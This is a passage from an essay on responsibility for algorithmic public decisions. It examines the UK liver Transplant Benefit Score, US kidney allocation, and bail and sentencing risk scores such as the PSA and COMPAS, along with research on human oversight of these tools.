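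The objection is most convincing when applied to people who can change the outcome. Guilt can restrain a minister, who could set a different budget or rule, but not a caseworker who must tell an applicant that the last grant has gone and who had no say in how many there were. The caseworker's distress does little good, and Danaher is right that relieving it would be a gain. But relieving it does not require a responsibility gap. The agency can automate the refusals, or draw lots among equal claims, while the minister remains responsible for the budget and the rule.

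## Organ transplants and the formula that ranks patients

In January 1962 a dialysis centre opened in Seattle with far fewer places than people who needed them. Dialysis machines clean the blood when the kidneys no longer can, and the Seattle doctor Belding Scribner had recently found a way to connect a patient to one repeatedly. Doctors first ruled out medically unsuitable candidates, and an anonymous committee then chose among the rest. Its seven members were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon.

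The committee considered each candidate's age, sex, marital status, dependants, income, education, occupation, emotional stability and future potential. It had no formula and gave candidates no reasons for its decisions. After *Life* magazine described its meetings that November, critics objected that the members were rewarding people who lived as they did. David Sanders and the law professor Jesse Dukeminier wrote in 1968 that the Pacific Northwest was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". In 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to nearly everyone with kidney failure, and hospitals no longer had to choose dialysis patients by their social worth.

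In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the American legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt used dialysis as one of their main examples. They separated the decision about how much of a scarce good to provide from the decision about who gets it. A society can leave the choice of recipients to a market, accountable officials, a lottery or custom. Calabresi and Bobbitt thought that each method eventually offends some value, so societies switch methods as the drawbacks become visible. They were also interested in bodies that, like juries, reach a verdict without giving reasons, which lets a community choose between lives without stating how it ranks them. The Seattle committee worked in much this way, and it became hard to defend once the public knew what its members discussed.

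A government can't increase the supply of livers just by spending more, as Congress could with dialysis machines. The supply depends mostly on who dies, where and how, and no machine replaces a failed liver for long, so somebody has to rank the patients.

### How Britain ranks patients for a liver

Until 2018, British transplant centres received livers from donors in their own area and gave them to the patients whose need they judged greatest, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. In 2013 the responsible public body, NHS Blood and Transplant, set up a working group to find a better system, one with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group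 recommended in November 2014 ranking patients by how much they would benefit from a transplant.

The service considered ranking patients by need, utility or benefit. The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes these three aims and tells patients that they "would each pick a different person". Ranking by need puts the sickest first, so fewer people die waiting, but the sickest may not live long after the operation. Ranking by utility favours patients who would live longest with the new liver, who tend to be less ill. Ranking by benefit favours those who would gain the most extra life.

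The Transplant Benefit Score is a patient's expected survival over the next five years with the liver on offer, minus her expected survival over the same period without a transplant. To estimate these, the service fitted one statistical model to the records of people on the waiting list and another to the records of people who had received a liver. The current version uses 16 facts about the patient, such as age and blood sodium, and six about the donor. The models are learned from data, but a statistician can read their weights, which stay fixed until the service updates them. Matthias's lift, by contrast, rewrote its own rules while people were using it.

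The score is one step in a longer procedure. When a donor has died of a brain injury, the liver goes first to patients whose own livers have suddenly failed and to a few other priority groups. If none of them takes it, the software chooses at random between two groups. There is a 90 per cent chance that it offers the liver to patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, ranked by score, and a 10 per cent chance that it offers it to patients with "variant syndromes", ranked by how long they have waited. Variant syndromes are conditions such as unbearable itching that can justify a transplant even when the liver is not close to failing. The service bases the 10 per cent on how many such patients join the list.

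Each liver is offered to one named patient. The transplant centre has 45 minutes to reply, and the surgeon is responsible for accepting or declining on the patient's behalf. He cannot give the liver to another patient at the centre who he thinks needs it more. If he declines, it goes to the next person in the ranking, who may be in another city.

Doctors kept their discretion over livers from donors who die because the heart has stopped. Each of these livers goes to a local transplant centre, where the doctors choose the recipient. These livers are about twice as likely to fail. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts 6,623 British liver transplants between March 2018 and September 2025. A little over a third of them (2,389) followed an offer to a patient whom the score had put next in line.

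### Why five years?

Suppose a 30-year-old patient would live 4 years without a transplant and 40 with one, and a 60-year-old would live 1 year without a transplant and 10 with one. The transplant would give the younger patient 36 extra years and the older patient 9. But the score ignores everything after the fifth year. The younger patient therefore scores at most 5 − 4 = 1 and the older one scores 5 − 1 = 4, so the liver goes to the 60-year-old.

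A designer could have picked a different limit, with these results:

| Years counted | Score of the 30-year-old | Score of the 60-year-old | Who gets the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 | The 60-year-old |
| 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 1 = 9 | The 60-year-old |
| 13 | 13 − 4 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Tie |
| 20 | 20 − 4 = 16 | 10 − 1 = 9 | The 30-year-old |
| No limit | 40 − 4 = 36 | 10 − 1 = 9 | The 30-year-old |

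Nothing about either patient changes from row to row, yet the order reverses at 13 years.

The designers chose a five-year limit for a practical reason. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, quote their explanation that five-year data "were readily available" and longer follow-up was not. This is a reasonable statistical justification, since a forecast for 2060 would be largely guesswork. But leaving out the later years gives them a value of zero, and how much they should count is a moral question. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned officials that the limit "underestimates the gain in life years" for younger patients, and that the proposal did not consider what a long wait does to a young person's career and family.

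There is a moral case for giving the 60-year-old priority. Without this liver she will die within a year, whereas the 30-year-old has about four years in which another may become available. Anyone who thinks that saving people from imminent death matters more than maximising the total years of life gained would choose her. Others would choose the 30-year-old because a person of 60 has already had most of a normal lifespan, which philosophers call the fair innings argument. The service could have adopted either view openly. Instead, a gap in its records brought it closer to the first, while it told the public that it was maximising benefit.

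The limit also undermined the idea of benefit. About 85 per cent of patients survive at least five years after a transplant, so nearly everyone's expected survival with a liver comes out at about 4.5 years. The calculation then reduces to roughly

score ≈ 4.5 − expected years without a transplant,

which ranks people by how soon they are likely to die. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, even though the service's main reason for adopting it was that it would also take account of survival after the operation.

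### The complaints and the service's answer

In November 2023 the *Financial Times* published an investigation centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who needed a liver. As Narayanan and colleagues retell it, she learned by accident that a score would decide her place in the ranking. Her liver doctors knew very little about the score, and when she asked the National Health Service to explain it, she was told repeatedly that she would not understand. She also had no way to appeal. She eventually found a web calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, entered her own details, and saw how the score treated people of her age.

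Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. Modelling cited in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, supports the slightly weaker claim that many younger patients had to become extremely ill before they could expect an offer, while some older patients could expect one before they were ill enough to join the waiting list. Researchers applied the score to patients from the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh. Those aged 60 or over and those aged 25 to 49 were equally ill on the standard measure of severity, but the median score was 1,317 days for the older group and 706 for the younger. The model predicted that the older patients would survive 263 days without a transplant and the younger ones 861, with almost no difference in survival after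 a transplant.

*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) showed that the score predicted longer survival on the waiting list for a patient with liver cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it. Narayanan and colleagues suggest this could have happened because the service fitted separate models to the records of cancer patients and of everyone else, and the cancer patients in those records may have been healthier in other ways. Each model could look reasonable by itself, so the absurd result appeared only when someone ran the same imaginary patient through both. In the scheme's first three years, cancer patients rarely received a liver through the score. Defenders of the scheme replied that many cancer patients have more stable livers, and that an early transplant may do them little good if the cancer returns.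 Those reasons could justify giving some cancer patients lower priority, but they do not justify a model that raises a patient's predicted survival when a tumour is added.

Figures showed that younger patients waited on average 156 days longer than those over 60. The transplant service responded that it makes hard choices to save as many lives as possible, according to agediscrimination.info, a website on age discrimination law. The service had evidence for this claim from Allen and colleagues, who include its own statisticians. They found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years and that survival after transplant was no worse.

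That before-and-after comparison cannot show how much the score contributed, because Britain began sharing livers nationally at the same time. National sharing would have helped very sick patients in areas with few donors under almost any ranking. The service's later monitoring is also less favourable. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, and since then the figure has varied between 6 and 12 per cent from year to year. Even a large fall in deaths would not answer Meredith's objection, which was to how the scheme shared out the risk.

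### Revisions

The service updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, a change that Narayanan and colleagues attribute to the problem with cancer patients. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2021 paper for the specialist committee that oversees the rules, reports that statisticians got "unexpected results" when they first tried new data. They traced these results to the choice of which year's patients to use as the baseline, and the committee agreed to switch to a later group. In May 2023 the service also stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital, by setting that factor to zero. Each of these decisions could move people up or down the list, and few patients can have known about them. The service kept the five-year limit throughout these changes.

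A full review followed in 2025. The patient organisations asked the service to publish the calculation in an understandable form, reconsider how it used age, and count quality of life. One patient, who received a liver at 27, wrote that after two years of waiting they had secretly planned how to end their life. A score based on survival gives no weight to such suffering. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, the review's draft recommendations included a new score based on need, an end to using age as an unadjusted variable, an appeals process, and a calculator for people to see their own scores. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease often diagnosed in a person's twenties or thirties. It welcomed most of the recommendations but noted that the service had failed for over five years to make adjustments it had already agreed to.

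The policy that took effect in October 2025 still ranked patients by the Transplant Benefit Score. That December the service's medical director, Derek Manas, announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* (2025) that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the work to implement it. An Ian Rowe also co-wrote the letter about cancer patients, so a critic of the formula may now be responsible for replacing it.

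The service can change its rules quickly under pressure. After doctors and families protested that children waited five times longer than adults, it announced on 2 December 2026 that children would get much higher priority for adult donor hearts from the following week, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). The old rule had placed children behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, so parents could see what to object to. The liver scheme disadvantaged young adults through a time limit inside a subtraction in its formula, which was much harder to protest against.

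### Ten years of argument over American kidneys

The United States began to revise its rules for allocating donated kidneys in the early 2000s and adopted new ones in 2014. In *Voices in the Code* (2022), David Robinson treats this process as a rare example of the public debating an algorithm before it took effect.

The first major proposal, "Life Years from Transplant", closely resembled the British liver score. It would have ranked patients mainly by how much longer they were likely to live with a transplant than if they stayed on dialysis. It had no five-year limit, so it would have moved many kidneys from older patients to younger ones. The same subtraction without the limit would have given the two liver patients above scores of 36 and 9 instead of 1 and 4, reversing their order.

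The organ network published the idea, held public meetings and released simulations of which groups would gain and lose. Older patients objected, and critics doubted that the predictions were accurate enough to rank patients. The network dropped the proposal. It then suggested offering most kidneys to patients close in age to the donor, until federal officials warned that this could break the law against age discrimination.

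The adopted rule is a compromise. The 20% of kidneys likely to last longest go first to the 20% of patients likely to live longest after a transplant. For the remaining kidneys, waiting time matters most, with extra priority for patients whose immune systems would reject kidneys from most donors. The network also began counting waiting time from the start of dialysis, even if a patient joined the list years later. This helped patients, many of them Black, whose doctors had been slow to refer them.

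Throughout this debate, people overlooked the blood test used to estimate kidney function. Patients who are not yet on dialysis can start to build up waiting time once their estimate falls to 20 or below. Laboratories calculated the estimate with an equation that raised the result by about 16 per cent if the patient was Black. A Black patient whose result would otherwise have been 18 therefore scored about 20.9 and could not yet start to build up waiting time. The equation was part of routine medicine, not the allocation formula, so people arguing about the formula had little reason to look at it.

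The network banned race-based estimates in 2022. From January 2023 it also required hospitals to find the Black patients on their lists who had lost waiting time because of the old equation, and to restore that time. By the spring of 2024 more than 14,000 people had received extra time, an average of about two years. Nobody had to establish who was to blame before the network acted, but the correction came too late for patients who had died waiting.

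Narayanan and colleagues admire the American process but point out that it left a much worse system in place for about a decade. Public meetings also favour people who are well enough to travel and confident enough to speak. More public participation would not necessarily produce a kinder rule. The Seattle committee, made up mostly of laypeople, ranked candidates by income and occupation.

Narayanan and colleagues also worry that prediction pulls institutions towards utilitarian ethics, because life years are easier to add up than considerations such as what a patient deserves. No committee wants to decide how many points a patient should lose for drinking. The worry is reasonable, but the American rule suggests that institutions can resist this pull. That rule is also a formula, and it gives great weight to how long people have waited, which does nothing to maximise life years. Britain's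 reserved ten per cent for variant syndromes is a smaller example.

### Who answers for a death on the list

If a candidate in Seattle died without dialysis, the family could not ask why he had been turned down, because they did not know who had made the decision. In Britain before 2018, a family could at least ask the doctor who had given the liver to somebody else, though they might not have learned much. Narayanan and colleagues note that doctors traditionally made such choices without much formal reasoning or accountability.

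The score shifted responsibility for the ranking to the body that sets the rule. The transplant service's Liver Advisory Group writes the policy, another internal group approves it, and senior managers make the final decisions about changes. The service publishes regular monitoring reports, and in 2025 it had to defend the scheme's aims in a review that invited patients to comment. Parts of this responsibility are more demanding than anything a surgeon faced when choosing between two patients on his own ward.

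Meredith got little from it. She wanted to know why she ranked where she did, at 31 and seriously ill, but no one had a duty to tell her or the power to change her rank. The service shifted responsibility for the rule, but it came close to leaving no one responsible for the individual result.

Surgeons gained some relief of the kind Danaher describes, since they no longer choose who gets a liver from a brain-dead donor. They still answer for declining an offer and for the operation itself. They also still choose between their own patients when a liver comes from a donor whose heart has stopped, as a large share do. Dealing with patients may even have become more awkward, because surgeons have to explain to someone who is getting worse a score they did not design and may not understand. The patient organisations warned that this could damage trust between patients and doctors.

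PSC Support wants doctors to keep their discretion over the remaining livers until a new system has proved fair, and calls this discretion a "lifeline" for some of its members. Doctors have used it to help patients whom the score serves badly. But it also makes a patient's chances depend on which centre treats her, which the national scheme was meant to end. An override is technically possible, since the service let centres give a liver offered for one patient to another during the first wave of Covid-19, from March to July 2020, and then withdrew the permission.

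The American network cannot tell patients and families who lose out that its rule was right, but it can show them which alternatives it considered, who objected and why it chose this one. Those objections changed the proposal. Britain also consulted patients, and the most important objection to its liver score was on file in 2015, but the scheme started in 2018 with its limit intact. Consultation is worth much less if nobody has to answer the objections. Narayanan and colleagues found that even a 2024 paper by the scheme's developers, which discussed the limit as a weakness, did not mention its effect on younger patients.

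The proposed right of appeal matters because even a well-argued rule can produce the wrong result for a particular patient. It would give someone the power to reconsider an individual patient's rank, which no one has under the present scheme. PSC Support regards the public calculator as a precondition for appeals, since patients who cannot see their scores cannot tell whether they have grounds to appeal.

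## Bail decisions in the United States, where the judge keeps the last word

American judges who set bail have far more freedom than British transplant surgeons because the judges may disregard the formula in any case they hear. Soon after an arrest, and often in only a few minutes, a judge decides whether the accused person can go home on a promise to return to court, must first deposit money, or has to stay in jail. The decision is contentious because the judge must weigh the liberty of someone who has not been convicted against the safety of people he might harm.

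About two-thirds of the people in American jails are waiting for trial, according to figures in Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025). Reformers hoped that statistical forecasts would help judges release more of them without increasing crime. Albright cites an estimate by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that jail populations could fall by 42 per cent, with no change in crime rates, if an algorithm made the bail decisions. But judges still make those decisions, so the effect of a forecast depends on how they use it.

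### How a criminal record becomes a recommendation

A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a person is to miss a court hearing or face a new arrest before trial. Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment, which the philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures paid researchers to develop. It uses the person's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race or gender. Statisticians derived the weights from about 750,000 past cases, but a clerk could add up the points by hand.

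Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the full table. Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanour conviction, and one missed hearing in the past two years.

| Fact | Points for missing court | Points for a new arrest | Points for a new violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
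| Charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One recent missed hearing | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Final score | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No violence flag |

If the arrest had come after his 23rd birthday, his total for a new arrest would have been 5 and his final score 4.

These scores are forecasts, which courts must still turn into recommendations. *How the PSA Works*, by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, requires each local court system to write a "Release Conditions Matrix", a policy that matches scores to conditions of release. Two counties can therefore make different recommendations for the same defendant.

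In Kentucky, the choice of cut-off score greatly affected how many people were recommended for release without money bail. The state's own checklist ran from 0 to 24 points, and in June 2011 a new law recommended such release for everyone who scored below 14. That covered 90 per cent of cases, whereas judges had previously granted it in only 32 per cent. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. The statistics did not require either number, and legislators chose 14 because they wanted fewer people to face money bail.

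### A secret score at sentencing

Courts also use risk scores after conviction, and the leading case on them concerns sentencing. Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and taking a car without the owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included results from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates people from one to ten on several kinds of risk, and he was rated high risk on all of them. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway, and the judge mentioned them when he ruled out probation. He gave Loomis two consecutive sentences that included six years in confinement.

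COMPAS is much harder to check than the bail checklists because its developer, Northpointe, treats the weights as a trade secret. Loomis could verify the facts in his file, such as his 12 earlier arrests, but he could not find out how the software combined them. He argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld Loomis's sentence but restricted the use of COMPAS risk scores. A judge may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or treat it as the determining factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report that contains a COMPAS score must warn in writing, among other things, that the weights are secret, that the score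 describes groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about whether it rates too many members of minorities as high risk. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack explained in a separate opinion that judges may consider COMPAS scores but may not rely on them.

The distinction is difficult to enforce. The sentencing judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the justices took this as a sign that he had used it properly. Loomis had grounds for complaint only if the score had changed his sentence. Only the judge could have known whether it had, and even he may not have known, since people are often poor at identifying what influenced them.

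Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but thought the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and got few answers. The court had also refused to let Northpointe file a brief, even though, Abrahamson wrote, the court "needed all the help it could get". Under the ruling, the sentencing judge is responsible for the sentence, but nobody has to explain the score to the defendant.

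The secrecy may also have been unnecessary. Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS did. A state could publish a formula like that in full.

### What a better forecast would leave open

Even if the formula were published, a judge would still have to decide what to do with the result. The 21-year-old shoplifter gets two extra points because young people are more often arrested again. Yet courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, since the young are less to blame for what they do. The judge has to weigh his higher risk of rearrest against his lesser blame.

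A judge also needs to know more than what will probably happen if a person goes free. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, point out that such a forecast does not show whether bail would help. Some defendants would stay out of trouble in any case, and others would be arrested again whatever the judge did. Cash bail prevents crime only among the rest, and it may make some defendants more likely to offend, perhaps because they lose a job while in jail. A person with a high score could be someone bail would restrain or someone it would not affect. Judges must also decide how bad it is to jail a person who would have done nothing wrong, compared with releasing one who commits a crime.

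The most bitter dispute has been about race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. It found that black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been rated as higher risk. Northpointe replied that the scores were fair because a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for either group. Both descriptions can be accurate, as the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in a 2017 paper with a short piece of algebra:

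FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who would be arrested again if released. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share the tool flags as high risk among those who would not be arrested again. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who would be arrested again. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share the tool fails to flag among those who would be arrested again.

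In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.5, a tool with a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 flags 300 of the 500 people who would be arrested again. Because only 60 per cent of its flags are right, it must also flag 200 of the other 500, a false positive rate of 0.40. In a second group of 1,000, with a base rate of 0.3, the same tool correctly flags 180 of the 300 who would be arrested again and wrongly flags 120 of the other 700, a false positive rate of 0.17. The tool is equally reliable for both groups in the sense Northpointe meant, yet people who would not be arrested again are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to the first group.

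A designer can equalise the false positive rates, but only by making something else unequal:

| What the designer keeps equal | What then differs | Group with base rate 0.5 | Group with base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV at 60%, FNR at 40% | Harmless people flagged (FPR) | 40% | 17% |
| FPR at 40%, FNR at 40% | Flags that are right (PPV) | 60% | 39% |
| PPV at 60%, FPR at 17% | Future arrests missed (FNR) | 74% | 40% |

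No programmer can remove all three inequalities unless the base rates are the same or the tool never flags a harmless person, so someone must choose which one to accept. The option in the middle row would wrongly flag 160 more people in the second group without sparing anyone in the first, which seems a poor way to achieve fairness. The option in the last row would protect harmless people in the first group but would miss nearly three-quarters of those who will be arrested again, whose victims might well live in the same neighbourhoods as the people it protects.

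Some statisticians conclude that unequal false positive rates result from unequal base rates and are not a sign of discrimination. Critics answer that the base rates are themselves suspect, because they count arrests, and police patrol some neighbourhoods more than others. A judge who sees a single score cannot tell how its designers dealt with these problems. Only the designers and the officials who adopted the tool could be asked to defend that choice.

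### What judges did with the scores

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the economist and law professor Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky. After a 2011 law made risk assessment compulsory there, judges changed how they set bail, but the number of people released before trial rose only slightly. Missed hearings and new crimes also increased. Over time, judges went back to their old habits.

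Virginia had a similar experience with a score for sentencing people convicted of non-violent felonies. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found that people with high scores received longer sentences and people with low scores shorter ones, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because judges kept giving young defendants lighter sentences despite their high scores. The judges may have been applying the older principle that the young are less to blame, though a statistician might count this as an error. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) covers both states and emphasises how much judges differed in how closely they followed the recommendations.

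Sources disagree about whether Kentucky's tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that it did, but Stevenson found no such effect after allowing for different trends in different regions.

All these studies are difficult because a court can see whether a person it released came back, but not what a person it jailed would have done. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, addressed this by comparing judges with different release rates. They used data from a large city in the mid-Atlantic region, where judges often overrode the algorithm's recommendations. When they did, 90 per cent of the judges made less accurate decisions than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent made more accurate decisions than the algorithm. These judges seemed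 to make better use of information it lacked, and reacted less to dramatic recent events.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the first of a modern bail score, gives more direct evidence. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and the judge received the Public Safety Assessment only when the number was even. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analyses the first 1,891 cases. The two groups, with and without scores, each had about 945 people, and the judge released 705 from each without cash bail.

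Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues looked more closely at a slightly updated version of these data in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). The scores did affect some decisions, raising agreement between judge and recommendation from about 70 to 75 per cent of cases, but they did not make the decisions more accurate. Following the recommendations alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, mainly by imposing cash bail on more people who would have caused no trouble.

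The apparent conflict with the result from the mid-Atlantic city depends partly on values. Ben-Michael and colleagues' main measure treats a needless cash bail and a harmful release as equally bad. Dane County's policy recommended cash bail in more than a third of cases, while the judge deciding alone imposed it in a quarter. Because most people behave well when released, a stricter policy will produce more errors on this measure even if it ranks people well by risk. A county that gave more weight to preventing crime would judge the same recommendations more favorably.

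Newer results from Utah suggest that a score can influence decisions more when it recommends more leniency than the judge would otherwise show. Imai and colleagues report on 9,855 cases from four counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. Judges who did not see the score imposed cash bail where it favoured release in 52.7 per cent of all cases, compared with 46.1 per cent for judges who saw it. Among people for whom the score favoured release, the share who went free rose from about 20 to 28 per cent when judges saw it. Judges still rejected most of the lenient recommendations.

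A trial in one county is a poor guide to another because its results depend on how the particular judges use the tool. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) makes this point with the Dane County data, by simulating judges who respond to the score in different ways and observing how the estimated effect changes.

### Cover for a lenient decision

Most of these studies treat a score as information, but Albright asked whether a recommendation also changes what a judge risks by making a decision. Kentucky allowed a good test because judges there could already hear whether a defendant was at low, moderate or high risk before a new law in June 2011. The law left the calculation unchanged and added a recommendation against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. If judges cared only about the forecast, the recommendation should have made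 no difference.

The law's recommendations made a considerable difference. Albright compared about 131,000 bail decisions before and after the change, using high-risk cases as the control group because the law gave no recommendation for them. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 per cent, in the low- and moderate-risk groups. Albright then compared people just either side of the cut-off, who had nearly the same score but different recommendations. After allowing for judges who had not asked about risk levels before the law required them to, Albright estimated that the recommendation raised lenient decisions in these borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent from a base of about 16 per cent, or about five or six more people in every hundred.

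Some of the best evidence comes from the easiest cases, those of people accused of a misdemeanour who had no risk factors. A "low risk" label gave the judge no new information in these cases, but lenient decisions still rose from 66 per cent to about 81 per cent.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge bears for a visible mistake. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 25 per cent chance of being arrested again. She gives the blame for a release that goes wrong a weight of 10, and the drawbacks to her of setting money bail a weight of 2. The expected blame from releasing him is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, which is more than 2, so she sets bail. If the legislature recommends release, she can respond to a new arrest by saying that she followed the state's policy, which reduces the weight of the blame to 6. The expected blame is then 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, so she releases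 him, even though her estimate of his risk has not changed.

The findings fit this account but do not prove it, because Albright observed decisions and did not measure how much blame judges expected. Judges may instead have followed the recommendation because they respect the legislature, or because an override required a reason, even if a couple of words over the phone were enough. Survey experiments can test whether the public blames a judge less for following advice.

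Still, some evidence suggests that judges think this way. Albright cites reports that New York judges routinely told courtrooms they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Officials also seem to risk blame when they depart from a risk assessment. After a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, when they were under public scrutiny. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct before trial changed little.

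These tools also seem to appeal to officials partly because they offer protection from blame. Wenzelburger's *Blame Avoidance Strategies and the Use of Algorithms in Public Policy* used documents and interviews to study Eau Claire County, Wisconsin, an early adopter of COMPAS. The software appealed to officials there because it replaced a general feeling of uncertainty with a statistical risk, and because they could use it to deflect blame for decisions that might turn out badly. They were very open to the tool even when they knew little about how it worked. The study covers only one county, but it is better evidence of the motive than most.

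Deflecting blame can sometimes be good. A judge who releases a man who then commits a murder may be named in the newspaper. If she jails someone who would have come back to court, nobody will ever find out, because he had no chance to prove it. Judges therefore have a strong reason to be too harsh. A recommendation of release partly corrects this, so relieving officials of unfair blame, as Danaher wishes to do, also has a practical benefit for the people they judge.

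When a risk score shifts responsibility for a bail decision away from the judge, it matters who takes it on. Kentucky's legislators set a cut-off of 14 in a public law, so voters who thought it too generous knew to blame them. Responsibility moved fairly clearly from judges to legislators. When a judge points to a COMPAS score, the defendant cannot check how it was calculated because the method is a trade secret, and some of the responsibility for the decision may disappear.

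### Is a human check worth having?

Ben Green thinks policymakers expect far too much of the person who has the last word. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 such policies. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. European law relies on similar ideas. Green argues that people cannot reliably provide this oversight, because they follow bad advice, reject good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. In his view, requiring oversight makes matters worse by reassuring the public about tools that might otherwise have met more resistance. An agency can buy a flawed algorithm, assign an official to oversee it and blame the official for whatever goes wrong.

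*Loomis* fits this description quite well. The justices had serious doubts about COMPAS and responded by giving judges a list of cautions. They did not require the state to show that reading the list would help judges use the score better.

One reason people make poor supervisors is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. In flight simulators, people with an automated aid miss problems it fails to report, while people without the aid notice them. But judges in Utah and Kentucky rejected many recommendations, so blind obedience is not their main problem. Green's argument does not depend on automation bias, since an override is useful only if judges can tell when to use it.

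A score may also change how much weight people give to risk. In an experiment by Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen, 2,140 members of the public made simulated government decisions, some about pretrial release. The risk assessment made people in the bail task more sensitive to differences in risk, which slightly widened the racial gap in detention. Their forecasts improved, but the shift in priorities offset some of the benefit. The participants were not judges, who have training and established habits, so the size of the effect may differ for judges.

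When an automated system fails, its human supervisor can end up taking the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and those behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. Public discussion focused more on their mistakes than on a system that had left them unprepared.

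A bail judge is only partly in this position. She has legal authority to reject the score, and often does, so it is fair to ask her to explain her decision. The idea fits better when she has three minutes, a paper file and a score she cannot examine. It also has to account for politics. Following the recommendation gives the judge some protection, and although she is formally free to override it in either direction, releasing someone against it carries much more personal risk than detaining someone against it.

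Green warns convincingly against assuming that human review works, but there is evidence that it sometimes does. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-abuse hotline use a risk score when deciding which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told the staff about the fault, but they had other information about the families and could see that the score did not fit it.

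In a broader review of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) similarly found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI to begin with, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

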